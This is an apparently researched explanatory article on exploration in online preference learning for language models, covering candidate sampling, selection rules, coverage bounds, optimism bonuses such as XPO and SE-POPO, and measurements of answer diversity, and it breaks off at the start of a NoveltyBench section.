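# Finding different answers when a language model's samples keep repeating a few: exploration in online preference learning

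## How online preference learning gets its candidate answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and thousands of these choices are used to train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. Developers use RLHF for tasks such as writing short poems, where hardly anyone could write down a rule for what makes an answer good but most people can pick the better of two.

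RLHF is part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides modern post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format from examples; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

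Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons first, on answers from a fixed source, and then trains the model. Online RLHF alternates between collecting comparisons and training, so each new batch compares answers from the current model. The usual reason for going online, given in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), is that the range of answers in a fixed dataset limits how efficiently an offline method can learn. Going online only partly removes this limit, because if the model keeps writing the same few answers in different words, the new comparisons keep covering those same answers.

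### One round of the loop

Theorists treat a language model as a policy, which here means a probability distribution over possible answers for each prompt. One round of online preference learning then runs like this:

1. A prompt arrives.
2. The policy writes N answers to it, which form the candidate pool.
3. A selection rule picks two of the N.
4. A person, or a model in place of a person, states which of the two is better.
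5. The reward model, whose job is to predict such choices, adjusts to the new comparison.
6. The policy shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and the next prompt meets the changed policy.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran this loop at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The policy wrote sixteen answers per prompt, one pair of them went to the rater, and both models changed a little after every batch of 64 prompts. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Simulated raters let researchers rerun an experiment under many selection rules at low cost, but the preferences are another model's approximation of human ones.

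The randomness in step 2 comes from how a model picks each token. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is the number that divides the scores before they are converted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives the probability of a token with score z as proportional to e^(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is 10 times as likely at temperature 2 and 10,000 times as likely at 0.5. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range in rejection sampling, a related method that fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring answers. Asghari and colleagues instead drew each token from the five most likely, which rules out any answer that needs a lower-ranked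 token at any position.

Steps 4 and 5 rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer one number, its reward. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Under the formula, a rater prefers an answer with probability 50% if its reward equals the other answer's, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. Refitting the reward model means changing its weights so that the formula assigns higher probability to the choices raters made.

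For the policy update in step 6, Asghari and colleagues used a rule that raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in a pair. The size of the step is the predicted probability that the answer beats its partner, minus one half, plus a small positive constant that they added because performance otherwise fell sharply late in training. Ignoring the constant, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a push of +0.3 and its partner a push of −0.3. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights, whereas many other methods penalise distance from a fixed starting model, the reference policy. An answer that the policy did not write contributes no term to the update. Its probability may still change, since all answers share the same weights and the probabilities must add up to one, but it cannot rise by winning a comparison.

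Online direct preference optimisation, one of the variants Lambert describes, trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model, but it still generates its answers from the current model.

Much of the evidence on candidate pools comes from outside the training loop, from best-of-n and pass@k. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, which improves the output without changing the model's weights. Pass@k applies to tasks with a right answer, and is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single draw is correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k comes closer to measuring what the pool contains, because it counts any correct answer in the sample, while best-of-n can miss a good answer that the reward model scores too low.

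### Choosing candidates and producing them

"Exploration" has two meanings in this literature, and most of the early work on language models concerns only one of them. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses "passive exploration" for comparisons in which both answers are plain samples from the language model. Active exploration tailors interactions to elicit useful feedback. The paper's active agents draw 100 candidates from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and differ in how they pick two to compare. Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward. Infomax picks the pair for which the predictions of several reward models differ most. Double Thompson sampling picks one of those reward models at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats the process for the second answer. This method needed the fewest comparisons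 in the paper's tests.

All three algorithms start by sampling N answers from the language model. They actively choose among these answers but do not influence how the model writes them. Even the requirement that the two answers differ is weak, because the passive algorithm redraws the second answer only until it is not identical to the first, so the two may differ only in the placement of a comma.

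Choosing well among candidate answers can reduce the number of comparisons needed. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full algorithm of Asghari and colleagues matched their offline baseline trained on 200,000, though part of that gain came from training online. Producing candidates worth choosing among is a separate task. Structured exploration is any procedure that deliberately seeks different kinds of answer instead of relying on the policy's own randomness.

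Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, separate generating answers from picking a pair. Their candidates come from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, and the pipeline randomly assigns each prompt a guiding principle (helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty) to make the answers more varied. This addresses how answers are produced, but the variety comes from models other than the one being trained. The pipeline also creates a dataset for later training, so the model trained on the comparisons does not write a new pool of candidates after each round. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that instead add an exploration bonus to the policy's training objective. This bonus changes what the policy writes in later rounds, whatever rule then picks the pair.

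### Selection without variety

Infomax and similar methods need a measure of uncertainty, which usually comes from an ensemble of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. The models end up close together where the comparisons settle which answer is better, but keep some of their initial differences elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates what the data leave uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, and Asghari and colleagues used a hundred on top of Gemma.

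In this example, an ensemble of five reward models compares two pairs of answers. The answers in one pair are paraphrases of each other, while those in the other differ in substance. The reward differences below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Reward model | Paraphrases: difference | Paraphrases: probability | Different answers: difference | Different answers: probability |
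|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.495 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.3 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Standard deviation | | about 0.007 | | about 0.26 |

The second standard deviation is nearly forty times the first. (Both use the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of models, as infomax does.) With both pairs in the pool, a rule that maximises disagreement picks the different answers every time. But the rule can only choose from answers in the pool. If those are all paraphrases, it still picks the pair with the most disagreement, even though the standard deviation is only 0.007. The rater then compares two answers so similar that the choice is close to a coin toss.

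Asghari and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. Among the sixteen candidates, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule could select two different answers because one of the sixteen samples happened to be "Neutral."

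However, low disagreement between reward models doesn't prove that two answers are paraphrases. If all five reward models score one answer 3 points above the other, they all give it a 95% chance of winning, so the standard deviation of their predictions is zero no matter how different the answers are. A rule based only on disagreement will therefore treat a varied pool much like a pool of paraphrases if the reward models agree on how its answers compare.

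### How many draws a rare answer needs

A mode is a group of answers that differ in wording but mean or do essentially the same thing. If the policy gives a mode probability p and draws are independent, the chance that the mode is missing from n draws is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p draws when p is small. The table compares that number with the two draws in a bare pair and with the pool sizes in the two Google DeepMind experiments.

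| Probability of the mode | Chance it appears in 2 draws | In 16 draws | In 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 81% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.16% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A larger pool therefore helps with uncommon modes, but it barely helps with very rare ones, even at the largest size practical for each prompt in training. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with "belongs to the mode" in place of "is correct".

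Human feedback can pick out a rare good idea only if the pool of candidate answers contains it. If one answer in a million contains the idea, a pool of 100 will include it for about one prompt in 10,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues open their paper with the hope that a model could generate millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and that human feedback could identify it, because rating an idea is easier than having it. That reason is plausible, but their example assumes that the ingenious idea is already in the pool.

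Two effects complicate this calculation, one making rare modes easier to find and the other making them harder. First, a training run visits many prompts, and some modes recur across them, such as a habit of questioning the premise or a particular proof technique. Over 20,000 prompts with sixteen answers each, a mode that has probability 0.01% on every prompt would appear about 32 times. If the selection rule picks some of those answers and raters like them, the reward model may also score the mode highly on other prompts. Second, p changes during training. Every update that makes the common winners more likely must make other answers less likely, and when a rare mode's probability halves, the number of draws needed to find it doubles. Post-training does seem to concentrate models on few modes, but how much it does so has to be measured.

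### What counts as a different answer

Whether two answers belong to one mode depends on which differences one cares about. For a story prompt the relevant difference may be the idea, for a contested question the stance, and for a mathematics problem the strategy or the final answer. Two answers can match on one of these and differ on another. Asghari and colleagues include a problem in which a man would have walked 20 km more at 14 km/h than he did at 10 km/h, and the task is to find how far he walked. The model trained with their exploration method divided the extra 20 km by the extra 4 km/h, got five hours, and answered 50 km. The offline model set up two equations, made an algebra mistake, and answered 33.33 km. Without the mistake it would also have reached 50 km, and the two solutions would be one mode by final answer but two by strategy. Anyone counting modes therefore has to state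 which criterion they are using.

Varying the tokens does not guarantee answers that differ in substance. In a survey mostly about reasoning tasks, Yang and colleagues write that temperature sampling does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration, and that a model can produce many variations of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy. They raise the same concern about methods that branch at chosen points in the text, since different branches may still follow one approach. Repeating an answer is not a fault when it is the only right one, and variety then matters only in how the policy reaches or explains it.

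Proposals for structured exploration fall into three families. The first varies the prompt by giving the policy the same question with different instructions, personas or hints. A mode with probability 1% under the bare question may have 30% under one of these prompts. The second varies the decoding, the procedure that turns token scores into text, by changing the temperature or the cut-off, or by sampling a large pool and keeping a spread-out subset. The third has the model list alternatives in a single reply, where it can see the earlier ones as it writes the next. The 3/p rule assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to listing, where the model can avoid repeating an idea it has just written. All three families are still limited to what the model is able to write, and theorists have tried to bound that using coverage, the probability that the reference policy gives to the answers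 of a better policy.

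## Mathematical results on what sampling can reach

Best-of-n can only return one of the n answers it draws. If an answer has probability p under the policy, best-of-n with any reward model returns it with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np. A perfect reward model reaches the first bound for the best answer. Both bounds also hold for a mode, with p as the mode's total probability.

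Another bound limits how far best-of-n can shift the whole distribution of answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far a new policy has moved from an old one. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-n moves at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the policy it samples, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 nats for n = 100.

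To derive the bound, let u be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer beats on reward. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1), a factor whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the answers that best-of-n returns, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties and repeated answers can only lower the result.

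For a rare mode, the np limit is much tighter than the KL bound. Raising a mode from one answer in a million to half of all answers requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats. Best-of-n can reach that divergence at about n = 1,360, but it returns the mode at most 0.14% of the time, because it mostly picks better answers among the common ones. So a large KL divergence is not evidence that a procedure has found a new kind of answer.

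### What the KL penalty allows

Training can go further than best-of-n, because each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have already changed. Most theorems about it use the same objective: the policy's average reward minus β times its KL from the reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(reference probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β),

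where r(y) is the answer's reward. If answer A has a reward 1 higher than answer B, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A against B by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 490 million at β = 0.05. A small β lets the policy favour answers that the reference policy almost never gives, but it does nothing to help an algorithm find them.

The formula also limits what these theorems show about variety. Two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, so if the reference policy produces one a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too. The objective measures whether training finds better answers, and a policy that finds one excellent answer and mostly repeats it can come close to the optimum.

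### A case where online DPO learns nothing

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model because it treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. It trains π so that these rewards fit the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Online DPO draws both answers in each pair from the current policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that online DPO can miss a much better answer for a very long time. Their example has one prompt and two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 1/2. The reference policy produces A with probability only ε = e^(−1/(8β)). The algorithm chooses between two policies, the reference policy and the optimal one.

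In the first round, both samples are almost certainly B. A comparison of B with itself fits every policy equally well, so the reference policy remains a valid choice, and the next round starts from the same policy. This repeats until A is sampled. With a probability of roughly 37%, A never appears in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, and the policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum during those rounds.

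| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds that may pass without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | about 134,000 |

The proof assumes that the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the reference policy. This is reasonable for real training, since a pair of identical answers gives a zero gradient and so leaves the policy unchanged. The assumption that B is a single string is less realistic. If B were a mode with many wordings, the policy would learn from comparisons which wording raters prefer, but still nothing directly about A.

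Xie and colleagues note that the same failure affects offline DPO and iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs before each update. Other researchers had argued that offline DPO is weak because it doesn't sample from the current policy. Sampling from the current policy doesn't help in this example, because that policy doesn't produce A either.

### How many draws any algorithm needs

The example might not apply to a cleverer algorithm. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore look for the minimum number of rewards any algorithm must collect and, counted separately, the minimum number of answers it must draw.

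Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest value over all prompts and answers of

(probability under the optimal policy) / (probability under the reference policy).

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the optimal policy gives a particular answer half the time and the reference policy gives it once in a million draws, the coefficient is at least 500,000. Roughly, the coefficient is the number of draws from the reference policy needed to see a high reward by chance. It is at most e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

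The coefficient is a ratio, so the tiny probability of any one long text does not inflate it. The formula for the optimal policy shows that an answer's ratio depends only on its reward and the prompt. If rewards do not depend on wording, every paraphrase has the same ratio as its mode, so the coefficient measures how well the reference policy covers modes.

The theorem concerns policies that reweight the reference policy using d numerical features of each answer. The algorithm may draw from any policy in this class, and it sees an answer's features only after drawing it. Foster and colleagues prove that for any such algorithm there are problems on which it must either collect rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of answers of at least the order of

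min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C ),

where C is the limit on the coverage coefficient and rewards have a range of 1. With enough features, the first term is too large to matter. At β = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000, and at β = 0.02 it is about 72 billion.

The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer, which a policy in the class will seldom produce unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction. An algorithm can search for that direction, which takes a number of draws exponential in d, or draw from the reference policy about C times until the answer appears.

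The lower bound applies to the number of draws, and the number of labels can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs a number of labels that grows with d² and does not depend on coverage. It first draws many pairs from the reference policy, but collects rewards only for a pair whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It then fits a reward model and draws new answers by rejection sampling, which takes samples from the reference policy and is more likely to keep those with high estimated reward. The algorithm ignores the estimate for an answer when the labelled pairs give too little information about it.

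This supports drawing large pools and labelling few pairs, as long as enough compute is available. The finished policy still works by rejection sampling, so each answer it gives a user can take on the order of C draws.

Searching in steps can reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose a good answer consists of 30 steps, each half as likely under the reference policy as under the optimal one. The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's is 2 for each step but 2^30, about a billion, for the whole answer. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of draws depends on the ratio per step for an algorithm that can restart from partial answers. Their proof assumes that the optimal policy has a simple form at every token, which their other assumptions don't guarantee.

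The lower bound comes from a constructed worst case, and it doesn't give the coverage coefficient of any actual model. The policy class corresponds to a network in which only the last layer is trained. Foster and colleagues call extending the results to other networks perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

### Optimism bonuses

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard remedy for passive exploration, called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world consistent with its data. It then either collects a high reward, if that view is right, or gets data that correct the view.

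Three methods from 2024 bring this idea to RLHF: XPO, which is the exploratory preference optimization of Xie and colleagues, SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, reduce all three to one objective. It selects the reward function r that maximises

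(how well r fits the comparisons) + α × (the best value that any policy could achieve if r were right),

where "value" means average reward minus the KL penalty.

In the two-answer example, the reward r fits comparisons of B with B equally well whatever value it gives A, so the added term can favour a high reward for A. The policy then begins to generate A, and raters can compare it with B. If A is worse, it will lose those comparisons, and fitting r to the data will lower its reward again.

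XPO achieves this with one extra term in the DPO loss. The formula for the optimal policy π under a reward r implies that the best achievable value for a prompt equals r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for every answer y. For a fixed r(y), a lower log π(y) therefore corresponds to a higher value. XPO draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and adds α log π(y) to the loss for each answer y from the reference policy. This trains the policy to fit the comparisons while giving less probability to answers the reference policy usually produces.

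Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on the "coverability" of the policy class, not on how well the reference policy covers good answers. Coverability is the worst ratio that remains under the single sampling distribution that best covers all policies in the class. In the two-answer example, giving each answer half the probability keeps every ratio at 2 or less, while the coverage coefficient is close to 1/ε, or about 270,000 at β = 0.01.

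### Whether a bonus can reach an answer that nobody has sampled

The guarantee for XPO assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find it. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty (the randomised exponential time hypothesis), no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class they study can be efficient in both labels and running time, even if its running time is allowed to grow as a power of e^(1/β). This result applies to XPO and to any other method that gets its exploring policies by minimising a loss over that class. In their proof, nearly all policies write the same uninformative answer, and finding an exception amounts to solving a hard logic problem.

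The two-answer example shows the difficulty. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and these scores determine the probabilities. When the reference policy writes B, the bonus lowers the probability of B, and A's score rises by an amount proportional to A's current probability. At β = 0.01 that probability is 0.0000037, so the first steps barely change the policy, whereas an exact minimiser would switch to A at once.

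In a real language model the answers share weights, so lowering the probability of some answers can raise that of unsampled ones by much more. But the bonus doesn't determine which unsampled answers become more likely, and these could be new ideas or longer versions of old ones. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with XPO and with their own method wrote slightly longer answers (average lengths of 2,346 and 2,358) than models trained with DPO (2,257). They attribute this to the bonus, since a policy can lower the log-probability of sampled answers by favouring longer texts.

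### Bonuses that cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the shared objective, taken literally, has no effect under a KL penalty. For a given reward r, the best achievable value is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. DPO replaces r with β log(π/π_ref), which turns e^(r/β) into π/π_ref. The average of π/π_ref over the reference policy's answers is the sum of π over all answers, which is 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the bonus is zero for every policy, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

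Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the best achievable value but doesn't change any predicted choice, so a useful bonus must first fix the constant. SELM does this by measuring rewards relative to an answer from the reference policy. VPO assumes a distribution of answers whose average reward is zero, but then substitutes rejected answers, whose average reward may not be zero. XPO derives its extra term separately. Li and colleagues accept that the bonuses work as implemented under KL, but object that the derivations don't carry over to other measures of distance from the reference policy.

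Li and colleagues study the alpha-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL and the Hellinger distance. For most of the family, the literal bonus is greatest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it discourages exploration.

Their corrected condition requires the bonus to push an answer's probability up more strongly the less likely past policies were to write that answer. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies. The General Exploratory Bonus is a family of formulas that meet this condition. Under KL, each formula averages, over the reference policy's answers, a function that falls as the policy's probability of the answer rises, such as −π or 1/π.

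A bonus can meet this condition without directly raising the probability of any rare answer. The bonus that SELM and XPO implement, −log π averaged over the reference policy's answers, pushes each answer's probability down in proportion to π_ref/π. If the policy currently gives two answers the same probability, but the reference policy gives one 10% and the other 0.01%, the bonus pushes the first down a thousand times as hard. The rare answer's probability rises only because the probabilities must add up to one.

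### Comparisons that carry little information

The guarantee for XPO contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is again the range of the rewards, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that factor. At R = 5, the square is about 490 million. Earlier guarantees depended on R in a similar way.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons against weak opponents. Suppose two answers have rewards 5 and 7, and their opponent has reward 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two answers win 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell which is better. Against an opponent with reward 5, they win 50% and 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to tell them apart. Methods that always compare the current policy with the reference policy run into this problem as the current policy improves.

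The SE-POPO method changes both the opponent and the bonus. It trains against one fixed policy for a stretch, then replaces that opponent with the improved policy and repeats. The bonus favours reward functions under which the policy would win more often against the current opponent, instead of those under which it would collect a higher reward. Each stretch improves on the opponent by at least a constant amount, so about R stretches are enough. The number of comparisons then grows with R^7 instead of exponentially. At R = 5, R^7 is 78,125, but the number of comparisons also depends on constants and other terms, so this figure is useful only for comparing growth.

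The proof assumes that preferences are linear in known features, that β is fixed at a value that is smaller when more rounds are planned, and that the KL from the reference policy to the best policy is limited. The last assumption is a milder form of coverage condition. The KL is at most the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so even a ratio of a million adds no more than 13.8 nats. As in the work of Foster and colleagues, learning under poor coverage can require few labels but still require many draws.

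Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the policy trained on pairs of its own answers beat the initial model 91.2% of the time, and the policy trained on comparisons with the initial model's answers beat it 89.4% of the time. Their win rates were almost equal after two rounds.

### Experiments with the bonuses

The three papers on bonuses report similar experiments. Each trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using another model as the rater. The baseline was three rounds of DPO without a bonus. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-Instruct-v0.3. In the table, "AlpacaEval 2" is a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model judges answers, with a correction for length, and "held-out" is the win rate against the starting model on new prompts from the training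 distribution.

| Experiment | DPO | XPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, held-out | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 (SE-POPO) |
| Li and colleagues, held-out, Llama | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3 to 75.0 (General Exploratory Bonus) |
| Li and colleagues, held-out, Mistral | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 to 81.0 (General Exploratory Bonus) |

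The gains are small. XPO beats DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2 in both papers that report this comparison, but on held-out prompts its results range from 1.3 points above DPO to 0.7 below. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed for training can shift win rates by three or four points, which is more than most of the differences in the table. SELM and VPO are no more consistent in the experiments by Li and colleagues. SELM scored 1.1 points above DPO on Llama and 0.9 below it on Mistral, while VPO was 1.5 points below DPO on Llama and 0.2 above it on Mistral.

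XPO used only two answers per prompt, yet it came close on many benchmarks to a model whose developers drew eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 against XPO's 29.4) but lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (23.1 against XPO's 27.2).

The version of XPO in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Both answers came from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues note can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. They also set the bonus to zero in the third round. This was sensible because they collected no comparisons afterwards, but it meant the bonus affected only two updates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, whatever the scores.

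Li and colleagues tested their proof more directly by training with the literal bonus, which should cancel under KL. On both models, the scores matched DPO's to the last digit.

Higher win rates need not come from more varied answers. Of these experiments, Li and colleagues' come closest to testing variety. With their bonus, the policy produced more answers to which the reference policy assigns low probability. They also measured distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences in a set of answers that are distinct. For four-word sequences, it was 0.842 with DPO and between 0.842 and 0.845 with the three versions of their bonus, which is hardly a change. Distinct-n also measures wording, so it could rise or fall without any change in the number of modes.

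Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence. They took 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Pass@16 | DPO | General Exploratory Bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
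| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

The gains mean that a pool of 16 answers contained a correct one more often. A bonus can therefore help with answers that are uncommon under the reference policy. The experiment does not show that the bonus finds answers the model never samples, because the training pairs already included correct answers. It also does not show whether the model used a wider range of approaches or used one approach more reliably, since either would raise pass@16.

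### Assumptions about models and raters

All the guarantees for training assume that the class of policies or reward functions contains the right one. A large neural network may well satisfy this, since it can represent many policies. But the bound for XPO grows with both coverability and the size of the class, and a richer class tends to increase both. Theorists can calculate these quantities for a two-answer example or a linear model, but for a network with billions of weights, the bound gives no usable estimate of how many comparisons training needs.

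The theorems also assume that every choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with one fixed reward function. Random errors that fit the formula only increase the number of comparisons needed, but a consistent bias can change what the policy learns. If raters mark down unfamiliar answers regardless of quality, an optimistic policy will try those answers, they will lose, and the policy will learn to avoid them, which is correct according to the ratings. The experiments above used reward models as raters, so they can't show whether people would have valued the answers that the bonus brought up.

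Sampling in practice also reaches fewer answers than the theorems assume. XPO's guarantee requires a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any policy in the class and the reference policy give to the same answer. The five-token cut-off that Asghari and colleagues used breaks this condition, because the ratio is infinite for any answer the cut-off rules out.

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues depends on which distributions an algorithm may draw from. Their construction has one prompt and a fixed class of policies for answering it. Adding an instruction or a list of the answers already given to the prompt can produce a distribution outside that class, and the bound then doesn't apply. Whether such a change makes a rare mode common depends on what the network learned in training and has to be tested by experiment.

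## Measurements of how many different answers current models give

The number of draws needed to find a missing answer depends on how often the model gives it, and none of the theorems gives that rate for a real model. Researchers estimate it by drawing many answers to one prompt, grouping those they judge to be the same, and counting the groups. The count depends heavily on how they judge sameness.

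### Four ways to compare two answers

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used cosine similarity to compare answers from more than 70 models. The method takes little compute, but it also reflects topic, length and tone, which answers to the same prompt tend to share even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that a pair of answers with the same idea has a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

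A classifier can learn to ignore some of these surface features. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand. They called two answers different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100. (Their appendix gives 71%, but that doesn't fit the F1 score of 0.811, a measure of false and missed matches, that they report alongside both figures.)

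Errors of this size can make a count too high or too low. The procedure compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if the classifier finds no match. Suppose the classifier got 20% of comparisons wrong at random. A model that repeated one idea ten times would score about 2 on average, and a model that gave ten different ideas would score about 5.5. Real errors are not random, and one model in the benchmark averages 6.74, so the classifier can't be merging different answers that often. But classifier errors could still account for a gap of a few tenths between two models.

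In the third method, a language model reads each answer and names its idea, which a person can check against the text. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to record what each metaphor about time compares time to. A second instance of the model, which had not seen these labels, named a comparison that the first had also recorded for 100 of 100 sampled answers in one set and 96 of 100 in another. The labels are therefore repeatable, but two instances of one model may draw equally fine distinctions between answers. Coarser labels would merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river" and lower the count of different answers.

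Researchers check automatic measures against human judgement. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), three annotators compared models on 50 practical problems and chose the one with the wider range of ideas. Semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply each other and calculates how evenly the model spreads its probability over the groups, agreed best with their choices. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.34 for distinct-n on two-word sequences. The test covered only three models. Human judgement is also slow, and it depends on the criterion people are given, such as whether changing the names makes a new story.

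A bare count of groups treats a mode that appears once like a mode that appears forty times. The effective number of modes takes frequency into account. If p is the share of answers in each mode, it equals

exp(−Σ p log p).

Two modes with 50% each give 2. One mode with 80% and another with 20% give 1.65, while one with 90% and ten more with 1% each give 1.74. The last two results are close, even though the 80% mode has one alternative and the 90% mode has ten. For exploration, the individual shares therefore matter as much as the summary number.

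### Ten answers to one prompt

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that different people would answer in many ways. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, such as requests to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, name an African capital or tell a riddle. GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

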